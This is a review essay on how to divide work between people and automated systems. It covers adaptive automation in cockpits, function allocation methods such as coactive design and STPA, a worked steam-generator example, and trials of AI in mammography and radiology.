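The two main kinds of dynamic allocation are adaptable automation, in which the person decides when to change the division of work, and adaptive automation, in which the system makes that decision, for example when it detects a high workload. The review *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) explains this distinction and recommends telling pilots why each handover happens.

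The most direct evidence that handovers reduce complacency comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). As in the 1993 complacency experiments, which had a very similar set-up, an automated system monitored the engines in a flight simulation. During the first 40 minutes with the automation, participants caught few of its failures. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show whether ten minutes of manual work would help an operator who then watches a reliable controller for a month.

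In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) cites that experiment to support the point that fully automating a task turns it into an extra monitoring job. He had 12 pilots fly a simulator in which a computer found and identified targets, then either fired the weapon or left the firing to the pilot. The pilots responded faster to a separate set of lights and gauges when they did the firing themselves, so a little more work on one task apparently improved their performance on another.

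However, Hancock had told the pilots to keep watching the automatic targeting and said he would ask how many targets it had destroyed correctly. Under strict separation, they could have ignored the targeting. The experiment is therefore evidence against making people monitor a fully automated task, but not against separating the tasks. Hancock also warns that each handover has a downside, so frequent switching is a poor long-term strategy.

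*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared dynamic allocation with fixed automation or manual work. On average, dynamic allocation improved task performance by 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by 0.50. It improved safety measures, such as responses to failures, by 0.30, which would put the average person using it ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. The 95% interval for the safety improvement runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the true benefit could be very small.

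These averages are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about complacency. The safety measures include situation awareness as well as responses to failures, and some of the comparison groups worked without automation, so they could not have been complacent about it. The paper does not list its 35 studies, so readers cannot easily check the figures. Systems that responded to the person's state, such as high workload, did best, and those that stepped in when performance dropped did worst.

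There is hardly any evidence on whether handovers preserve skill, although preserving skill is one of the main reasons for wanting them. None of Johnson's studies measured long-term skill. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### The US Army study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested displays and handovers together in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, setting radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any task and scored 80% to 85%, about as well as a novice or slightly better.

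Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. With voluntary handovers, the system suggested a change by altering the colour of a switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handovers, the system took over tasks and returned them automatically. The opaque display had only the switches, while the transparent display added a panel showing the pilot's estimated workload and the levels at which the system would act.

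The report concludes that transparency increased workload, and recommends opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. The table gives some of the average results. The report reverses some of its scores, but in the table a higher score on the first four measures means better performance.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
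| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload, as pilots rated it (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The averages support voluntary handovers fairly well. Pilots understood the situation better and did better on the radio task with either display when handovers were voluntary, although they did slightly worse on questions about what the instruments currently showed. Part of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, because one asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember that more easily if they made the choice themselves.

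The case against transparency is much weaker. The finding about workload comes from a combined analysis of ten measures, and the pilots' own ratings hardly differed. Only two of the measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, differed significantly between the displays, and both averages were better with the transparent display. Pilots also anticipated events better with it, although Vogl and colleagues state the opposite in the text of their report. Pilots did understand the current situation better with the opaque display. Unless Vogl and colleagues can explain these discrepancies, their study is a poor reason to hide what automation is doing.

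The study also does not show that voluntary handovers prevent complacency. The report counts looking less at an automated task as a sign of trust, and by that measure voluntary handovers did well. But the automation made many mistakes, so pilots who looked at it less may have been complacent. The study did not test whether they would catch a rare failure, which might have settled the question.

### Planted errors and accountability

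Where someone must keep watching, designers can try to make the watching more effective. A catch trial is a deliberate error that tests whether a supervisor is paying attention, such as a fictional threat in X-ray screening. Zerilli and colleagues find catch trials promising but do not consider them a real solution. They argue that planting errors makes a reliable machine seem less reliable, so it is a disguised way of using a worse tool.

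Catch trials would suit ACC's audit. If ACC planted five invalid claims among each week's 650, the auditors would have about one a day to find, instead of one every two months, and ACC would learn what share they catch. If they caught 60% of the planted claims, ACC could estimate from the seven real errors they found that the true total was about 12. This estimate would be sound only if the planted claims were as hard to spot as the real errors.

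Holding people accountable may also help. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey cautioned that this result was not conclusive. It also may not carry over to complacency, because it concerned automation bias.

The effect of accountability depends largely on what people are accountable for. In the trial of ACC's newer tool, staff had 72 hours to review each flagged claim, and one goal was to increase the percentage of decisions to suspend payments. If managers judge reviewers by their speed or by the number of suspensions, reviewers have a reason to agree with the tool.

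Strict separation also complicates accountability. Hancock notes that society may still hold a person responsible for a system after its designers have reduced that person to a passive monitor. It would be even less fair to blame people for outputs they were not allowed to see or change. If the machine's share fails, responsibility should fall on the people who chose the machine, set its thresholds and decided how often to audit it.

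## How can an assessment of system structure be combined with interface design?

Anyone planning to tell an operator to ignore a machine's share of the work should first find out what else depends on it. For example, ACC's assessments of its injury-prevention programmes depended on how the claims software coded accidents. In a system-structure assessment, designers try to find such connections in advance by analysing how functions, people and machines depend on one another. They then use the findings to revise the division of work and decide what the interface has to show.

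Designers first need to know which functions affect each other. For example, an aircraft's speed and the angle of its nose are linked. When a pilot flies by hand while an automatic throttle controls the speed, the two tasks look separate, but the pilot may have to correct the angle whenever the throttle changes the thrust.

Designers also need to know how fast a fault can spread. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. This figure is rough, and a well-practised response can be much faster. But if an unfamiliar fault does its damage within a minute, even a good display won't give people enough time, so a machine has to respond.

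Authority and responsibility matter because a person who answers for a machine's actions has to monitor them, which is work even if nobody has listed it as a task. Finally, designers need to know what information each party requires. Dickerson and colleagues note that operators will need new information as machines take on more of the work in new reactors, so the display should change when the division of work changes.

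### Five requirements and a simulated cockpit

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, set out five requirements for any division of work:

1. Each person or machine can perform each of its functions.
2. Each can perform all of its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The division needs only a reasonable amount of coordination.
4. The division suits the way the work unfolds over time.
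5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early.

The requirement about coordination is the most direct answer to Dekker and Woods's complaint that function allocation leaves out the new work it creates. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, such as flying a descent, from teamwork, such as entering a new instruction into the flight computer and checking the result. Every way of dividing the taskwork creates its own teamwork. Designers have to add this teamwork to each party's load, then check again that everyone can cope.

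Feigh and Pritchett give no procedure for finding a division that meets these requirements, but two companion papers offer ways to test one. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) describes how to build and run a computer model of a flight deck's work. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) derives eight kinds of measure from such runs, including workload, interruptions and mismatches between responsibility and authority. Improving one measure can make another worse, so designers have to consider them together.

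Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a report to NASA from the same research programme, compares four ways of dividing the work of a descent into Los Angeles. In the most automated one, air traffic controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer. In the mixed one, the computer manages the route and the pilot manages the descent. Even in the mostly manual one, an autopilot holds the heading and speed that the pilot selects.

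| Average or count | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions that belong entirely to one party, out of 21 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Interruptions to the pilot's briefings and checklists per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

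The mixed division gave the pilot the most to do because it required both the monitoring involved in the automated divisions and the data entry involved in the manual one. A comparison of what pilots and computers do best would not have shown this. The two automated divisions did not significantly reduce the pilot's actions compared with the mostly manual one, but they replaced much of the other work with monitoring.

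None of the four divisions of work did best in every situation. When air traffic control was late in clearing the aircraft to descend, the flight computer kept to a preset limit on the aircraft's descent rate, and the divisions in which the pilot controlled the descent directly did better. In an unexpected tailwind, the automated divisions did better because the computer kept adjusting.

However, the researchers used a simulated pilot rather than real ones. They assumed that it would not notice the preset limit and that, when overloaded, it would drop monitoring before most other work. Real pilots may well behave like this, but the simulation cannot show that they do. A team could use such a model to find overloads and gaps before anyone builds a cockpit, and then check the important ones with pilots, as Johnson's NASA report recommends.

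### KOMPASS

A simulation needs a detailed model of the work, which many workplaces do not have. KOMPASS, a method that the psychologist Gudela Grote and colleagues developed in Zurich for automated factories, relies on observation and discussion instead. Analysts study the work at three levels: the whole work system, each person's job, and the division between person and machine. At the last of these levels they apply four criteria:

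- process transparency, or how well people can form and keep an understanding of the process,
- dynamic coupling, or how far people can vary how closely the machine ties them to a particular time, place, procedure and degree of attention,
- decision authority, or who controls the information and the process,
- flexibility, or whether people can change the division as the work requires.

A design team then discusses the results, agrees on what the new system is for, and works out requirements for both the technology and the jobs. For the feedwater controller, the team would notice that the operator has almost nothing to do, which an engineer looking only at the valve would miss.

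This makes KOMPASS one of the better responses to the criticism that allocation ignores new work. It is less specific about what should appear on a screen, and two design teams could apply "process transparency" very differently. Its best-known applications are manufacturing case studies, which can show that a team found the criteria useful, but not that using them reduced accidents.

### Coactive design

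*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) provides a more direct route from the assessment to the interface. It calls a dependency hard if the job cannot be done without it, and soft if it only offers a chance to do the job better. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has a hard dependency on help with anything heavier. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain supports a soft one. Johnson and colleagues think good teams differ from great ones largely in how they handle soft dependencies.

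The designers start with an ordinary task analysis, which breaks the job into subtasks. They list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each subtask requires. Then they consider different arrangements in which one party performs the subtask and the others support it, and rate each party by colour.

| Colour | Party performing the subtask | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Can make it more efficient |
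| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designers use this interdependence table to choose which relationships to support. For each one, they ask who must observe what, who must predict what, and who must be able to direct whom. Observability and directability are the two requirements of Christoffersen and Woods, and predictability means that each party can rely on what the other will do next. The designers then build something that meets these needs, check how it has changed the other relationships, and revise the table.

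The last step proved useful in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. Johnson's team automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it, but the robot repeatedly failed. It could not detect whether it had grasped the hose, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check. The team first let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance. Any error still meant starting again, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

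In the contest's five hose runs, operators used 50 of these recordings and let half of them run without intervention. Eight recordings failed, and the team recovered each time. It won the contest with 52 of 60 possible points, while the runner-up scored 39.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one entry by the people who invented the method, and the teams also differed in software and skill. The operators were busy throughout because their robot often needed help, so their success is weak evidence of how well someone would perform after a year of watching a reliable controller.

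### A table for the steam generator

The feedwater controller is a harder test because it hardly ever needs help. The table below applies the colours to it with illustrative ratings, and a real plant's engineers and operators would have to supply their own. The automatic reactor shutdown is a separate system and is unchanged.

| Subtask | Controller performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Controller supports |
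|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the water level | Yellow: a sensor can drift | Yellow: can question an odd reading | Red: has no reading without the sensors | – |
| Adjust the valve | Green: fast and precise within the valve's range | Yellow: can limit or override it | Yellow: the gauge can mislead, and skill fades | Yellow: can suggest a position |
| Notice that water is going missing | Orange: has the flow readings but no rule for judging them | Orange: has to judge them | Yellow: may not look for months | Yellow: can compare the flows and raise an alert |
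| Find the cause | Orange: cannot inspect the plant | Orange: has to investigate | Yellow: may never have met this fault | Yellow: can show which readings changed first |
| Decide on a response | Red: has no authority beyond the valve | – | Yellow: may misjudge the urgency | Yellow: can estimate how long is left |

Measuring the level is rated yellow for both the controller and the operator's support, which means the operator can make the measurement more reliable. To do this, the operator needs a display that shows the readings from all the level sensors side by side and marks the one the controller is using, as well as a control that removes a faulty sensor from use.

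The operator needs to see the valve's position and how fast it is moving, and to be able to cap or hold that position. If the operator takes over, manual control should start from the valve's current position so that the flow does not jump. The controller should never return control to the operator without an alert that the operator has to acknowledge.

For the row about missing water, suppose that 500 kilograms of feedwater normally enter the steam generator each second, that the same amount leaves as steam, and that a leak just before the generator loses 10 kilograms a second. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1%, the two readings could differ by 10 kilograms a second without any leak, so displaying the difference at one moment would be of little use.

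Errors in a meter often change slowly, though. If the difference has averaged 2 kilograms a second for weeks and climbs to 12 within an hour, a leak is a likely explanation. The display should therefore show the difference as a trend, with its usual range marked, next to the water level. It should average the difference over several minutes, because the flows also differ briefly whenever the turbine draws more steam.

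The next question is when to alert the operator. The time before the controller runs out of room is

time left = (valve's limit − current position) ÷ rate of opening.

Suppose the valve is 70% open and its limit is 80%. The operator has an hour if it is opening by 10 percentage points an hour, but only ten minutes if it is opening by 1 point a minute. Ten minutes is just enough by Johnsen and Park's figure. An alert fixed at 70% would be early in the first case and barely in time in the second. A better alert would trigger when the estimated time left falls below, say, 30 minutes, or when the flow difference leaves its usual range.

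If the valve is at 50% and opening by 5 points a minute, only six minutes are left, and no alert can give the operator ten minutes. The plant then has to rely on the automatic shutdown. The same calculation therefore helps designers decide both how to design the display and how to divide the work between the operator and the machine.

For the last two rows, the operator needs an ordered list of the readings that changed and an estimate of the time left that they can see while choosing what to do. The operator also needs a way to reduce the reactor's power gradually, since a full shutdown might be more than a small leak requires.

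In an earlier *Coactive Design* paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues stress that such relationships have to work in both directions. One party can help another navigate only if the other's navigation software can accept the help. To add a cap on the valve, engineers therefore have to provide both a button on the screen and a controller that can keep working sensibly with the cap in place.

### What the table changes and what it misses

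The original allocation had the machine compare readings after an unexpected change in the water level. But the controller masks a small leak, so nobody had the job of noticing the lost water. The table shows this gap and suggests how to fill it. Many controllers already measure both flows to allow for the misleading gauge, and comparing the flows over time is easy for a machine and tedious for a person. The team should give the comparison to the machine and leave the operator to find the cause, which changes the allocation as well as the display.

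A careless team could easily overlook complacency. The colours in the table describe what someone is able to do, and any trained operator can subtract one flow from another, so the team might rate the operator green. The scheme does allow for unreliable performance, but the team has to remember to ask how reliable the operator will be after a year without a fault.

A display cannot fix every yellow rating. If the operator's manual skill is fading, for example, the operator needs practice, probably in a simulator. The table also rates subtasks one at a time, without adding up anyone's total load, so the team still needs Feigh and Pritchett's check that each party can perform all its functions together.

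The new features also create work. Someone has to calibrate the flow meters and deal with false alerts, and an operator can now remove a good sensor by mistake. The team should add these tasks to the table and go through it again. Perhaps the operator should be able to remove a sensor only when at least two others agree with each other.

### Starting from the work, or from the accident

Someone has to think of a subtask before it can appear in the table. Cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed, makes omissions less likely by starting from what the system has to achieve and the physical laws that constrain it. Analysts then study the decisions the work requires, the possible strategies, who could do what, and the skills people would need. The first stage can produce the abstraction hierarchy on which an ecological display is based. The hierarchy for a steam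 generator would include the conservation of mass, so missing water would be hard to overlook.

Analysts can use the same hierarchy for allocation by marking who performs each function and looking for awkward splits. Johnson's NASA report used this method to count the functions that belong to one party. The mixed division had an awkward split because the computer managed the route and the pilot managed the descent, although the two are closely connected. The counts depend on how the analysts draw the hierarchy, so a difference between 14 and 16 functions out of 21 should not decide the allocation by itself. The report also notes the common criticism that such hierarchies are static and extremely difficult to validate. Turning one into a running simulation helps, because engineers can compare its behaviour with that of a real system.

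Cognitive work analysis identifies the work that exists regardless of how people and machines divide it, but it is less suited to finding the extra work that a particular machine will create. The mode errors at Bangalore came from details of the A320's automation, which an analysis of what a descent requires could not have revealed.

Another approach is to start from the harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. It has four steps:

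1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

Megan France and John Thomas, also at MIT, extended the method to deal better with human controllers. Analysts ask how the person chooses an action, what the person believes about the process and the automation, and how those beliefs are updated. Suppose the danger is that the operator leaves the feedwater controller in control while water is escaping. The operator may believe that a steady level means no water is missing. This belief has been correct for years, and a display of the level alone doesn't show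 when it is wrong. The analysts would conclude that the interface needs to show this, and would arrive at much the same display of flows as before.

STPA suits cases like the China Airlines 747, in which the autopilot worked as designed. It can lead to changes in the division of work as well as the display, because one way to prevent a dangerous action is to remove someone's authority to perform it. But it identifies new work only where that work could contribute to a loss, so it may overlook a job that is merely dull, even though dullness can make people inattentive.

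Comparisons of STPA with older hazard analysis methods have often found that STPA identifies more scenarios involving software and people. The additional scenarios can make a plant safer, but only if some of them matter and somebody acts on them.

### Who takes part

An analyst at a desk is unlikely to know that a flow meter has been unreliable since its last repair, or that the night shift will have one fewer operator. In *Function allocation in complex systems*, Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd treat allocation as a decision for the organisation. They want it to be an explicit early stage that many people can examine, including the system's future users. They also want the choices based on evidence and framed in terms of risk, with repeated use of methods such as scenario planning.

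For the steam generator, a scenario might combine a slow leak, a faulty meter and a short-staffed night. Maintenance staff could explain how often the meters fail, and managers would have to decide whether to pay for another operator. This approach can uncover new work that engineers have not considered, and it involves people who have the power to change a bad division of work. But it depends heavily on who attends and whether anyone listens to them, and it does not by itself produce a display specification.

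Many organisations have no human factors specialist to do this work. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, presents a framework for people without that expertise. Users first model the existing system and its tasks, then design the division of work and the cooperation between person and machine, and finally assess the proposal for risks. The consortium developed the framework alongside two of the project's applications and revised it after feedback. It is meant mainly for improving existing systems and might need changes for an entirely new one.

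The framework was inspired by the hope of getting "80% of the results for 20% of the cost", which is not a measured result. The consortium warns that the framework will not ensure aviation safety on its own, because it mostly deals with people and leaves much of the technology and organisation to others. That limit is sensible, but a novice could complete all three phases and still miss the most important connection.

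Heuristics, or short rules for judging a design, take even less effort to apply. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents 14 of them, drawn from a review of 120 articles. They cover five things that a team of people and machines must do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, see other perspectives and coordinate. One rule is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly, and staff who can see the runner's normal rate will know why. Showing the trend in feedwater flow follows the same rule.

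Eight practitioners tried an early version of the rules on five designs. After revisions, 13 others each used them to rate two technologies, and Jalaeian and colleagues revised the rules again. The trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules, not whether operators caught more failures with the resulting designs. Because designers apply the rules to a particular technology, they are likely to improve its interface without asking whether the machine should have the job. The rule to defer to people is an exception because it concerns authority.

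### How well the methods answer the two objections

The two objections are that function allocation doesn't account for new work and that no interface can make up for a bad division of work. The table gives a judgement of how far each method addresses them.

| Method | Does it look for new work? | Can it correct a bad division? |
|---|---|---|
| Five requirements, with simulation | Yes, by counting coordination | Yes, if the team uses it early |
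| KOMPASS | Yes, by examining whole jobs | Yes |
| Coactive design | Yes, by rechecking after each change | Mostly, but it does not total anyone's workload |
| Cognitive work analysis | Partly | Partly, by exposing awkward splits |
| STPA for human controllers | Only where the work affects a hazard | Yes, by changing who has authority |
| Organisational view | Yes, if the right people take part | Yes, if they have the power to |
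| SafeTeam framework | Yes, in outline | Yes, mainly in existing systems |
| Joint-activity heuristics | A little | Rarely |

Coactive design is probably the best single choice for connecting the two approaches, because one table produces both a division of work and a list of what the interface needs. It is stronger when combined with Feigh and Pritchett's check on total workload and with STPA to look for dangers missing from the table. A small team will not want to do all three in full, but it could reasonably fill in the table for the whole system and use the other two methods only for functions whose failure could kill someone.

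There appears to be no direct evidence that any of these methods reduces accidents. Such evidence would be hard to get because accidents in the most dangerous industries are rare and no two plants are alike. The indirect evidence is patchy. Simulator results suggest that ecological displays help operators notice some unfamiliar faults before an alarm, but they support the displays, not the use of cognitive work analysis to divide up work. Johnsen and Park describe a project that used task analysis, eye-tracking and prototypes to redesign a ship's bridge. Users were highly satisfied and the project won safety and design awards, but this is weaker evidence than a count of errors.

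### Cost and expert judgement

Johnsen and Park answer the usual objection to human factors work, that it makes development more expensive, by pointing out that an accident can cost far more. Their examples are the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. That is true, but a method pays for itself only if it makes an accident less likely. For example, if an accident would cost $10 billion, a $2 million assessment is worth buying on financial grounds alone if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than 1 in 5,000. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve for a nuclear plant, but nobody has measured whether these methods achieve it.

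The work grows quickly with the size of the system, because *n* functions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might depend on each other. Twenty-one functions give 210 pairs, and 100 functions give 4,950. No team will examine thousands of pairs carefully, so teams have to guess which ones matter. A preliminary screening would help, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* (2025) screens out very little because it treats allocation as necessary unless complete automation is both mandatory and achievable, which is rarely true of a whole plant.

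Companies are more likely to pay for human factors work if regulations require it. Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 British finding that such regulations had a lasting effect on firms' willingness to consider this work. They add that two of the main international standards seldom name practical techniques for the activities they describe. A company that follows such a standard may therefore still have to choose its own technique, such as an interdependence table, a hazard analysis or a meeting.

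Like the nuclear procedure, all these methods depend on experts to judge whether to rate an operator green or yellow, how a model pilot behaves, or which beliefs a controller might hold.

A team can at least expose its guesses by having two groups fill in the table separately, ideally with operators in both, and then compare their colours. If the groups disagree about whether the operator would notice the leak, that question is worth testing in a simulator before anyone orders the display.

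## Does medical AI work better when it takes some cases or advises on all of them?

Ways of dividing work are easier to compare in medical imaging than in a power plant, because hospitals read huge numbers of separate scans and can often find out later which patients were ill. An AI that scores scans for signs of disease can decide some cases by itself, determine how many doctors read each scan, or show its score to the doctor as advice. The first two uses allocate work, while the third leaves the doctor in charge of every case and relies on them to use the advice well.

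The job also resembles watching a reliable machine, because radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* mentions this in explaining why German researchers tried AI in screening.

### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

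Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used software to give each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

The table combines the results in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, with the final results in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

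| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a large randomised trial in an ordinary screening programme, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers without significantly more false alarms.

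The result for interval cancers is weaker than the title of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases* suggests. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

Radiologists in the AI group also found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one screening earlier can still help the patient, but treating a harmless one does not.

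### Allocation and advice in one package

MASAI tested allocation and advice together. Radiologists saw the risk score of every scan. For scores of 8 to 10, they first looked at the scan without marks, then saw marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists, and write that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

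We therefore can't tell from the trial exactly how much each part contributed, but its design strongly suggests where the benefits came from. Allocation reduced the workload, since most scans lost their second reader. The extra cancers must have been detected because of the scores and marks, or because of the way the software sorted the scans, since no scan in the AI group had more than the usual two readers.

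Sorting may have helped by making cancer less rare among the highest-risk scans. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10, compared with about one in 200 under standard reading. Radiologists who find cancer that often have good reason to keep looking, as do baggage screeners who regularly see fake threats.

Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 lowest-risk scans, those scored 1 to 7. That is about one in 5,000, close to the rate at which ACC's auditors found wrongly accepted claims. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, which works out to roughly 100 hours of reading for each cancer found.

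In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan to a consensus meeting even if neither of them had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. It doesn't reduce the number of initial readings, but it prevents the AI from leading a radiologist to dismiss a correct suspicion.

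### Leaving the lowest-risk scans unread

The natural next step is to let the AI clear low-risk scans without a human reader, which Lång and colleagues list as a possible use. The MASAI trial offers only indirect evidence about this because a radiologist read every scan.

If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, the AI group in the first analysis would have needed about 16,000 readings instead of 46,345. It would also have missed six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found, unless symptoms had brought those women back. With only six cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high. The radiologists also knew these scans had low scores, so they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers that a more suspicious reader would have found.

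Even a good trial might not settle the question. Six missed cancers among 40,000 women would raise the rate of interval cancers by about a tenth if they all appeared before the next screening. MASAI included more than 100,000 women, but that was too few to distinguish a change of that size from chance.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results by early 2026. According to ScienceBlog, others are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. A trial that left AI-cleared scans unread would need to follow those women for several years, because nobody would have checked their scans for cancers the AI missed.

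An AI that clears scans by itself also lacks the safeguard in ACC's claims system, where the machine can make only the less serious kind of mistake. When the AI wrongly clears a scan, it makes the more serious kind, a missed disease. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, the AI could only add to the cases that people discussed.

### Advice on every chest X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested an AI that only gave advice. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with the AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes with neither. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

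The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' assessments 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

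Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Their model uses the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). It fits the data best with roughly these weights:

log-odds after advice = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence.

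Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 60% chance that this patient has it, while the AI estimates 40%. Since 40% is well above 10%, the AI's estimate taken alone is evidence for the condition, and it raises the odds by a factor of six. According to the formula, the radiologist moves from 60% to about 69%. But this counts the shadow twice, because the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. Since the AI's estimate is lower than the radiologist's, the right answer is probably below 60%.

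Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, because of these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, about half of the cases should go to a radiologist, usually without the AI's estimate.

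This is the best argument here for dividing cases between people and AI. It also shows why a single better-than-human threshold is too crude, since the AI beat most radiologists overall but did worse than them on cases where it was uncertain. However, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the benefits of this division from readings of mixed cases, and did not test how well radiologists would do if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

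The experiment seems to conflict with MASAI, where advice probably helped. One plausible reason is that a mark on a mammogram shows radiologists where to look, whereas they have to combine a probability with an opinion they already hold. MASAI's radiologists also had a clear instruction about the riskiest scans.

### A test of dividing the cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) directly tested dividing cases between people and AI, though in fact-checking and not in medicine. Untrained participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an assessment from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how accurate people were when they saw different AI assessments. They used the results to predict which arrangement would work best, then tested the prediction in a second experiment.

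| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

The AI's advice clearly helped when people had to decide every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest made almost no difference. The best policy let the AI decide when it estimated the probability that a statement was true at below 33% or above 69%.

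People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated true and false as equally likely. This could be complacency or a sensible use of time, but either way it makes human checks of the AI's most confident answers less valuable.

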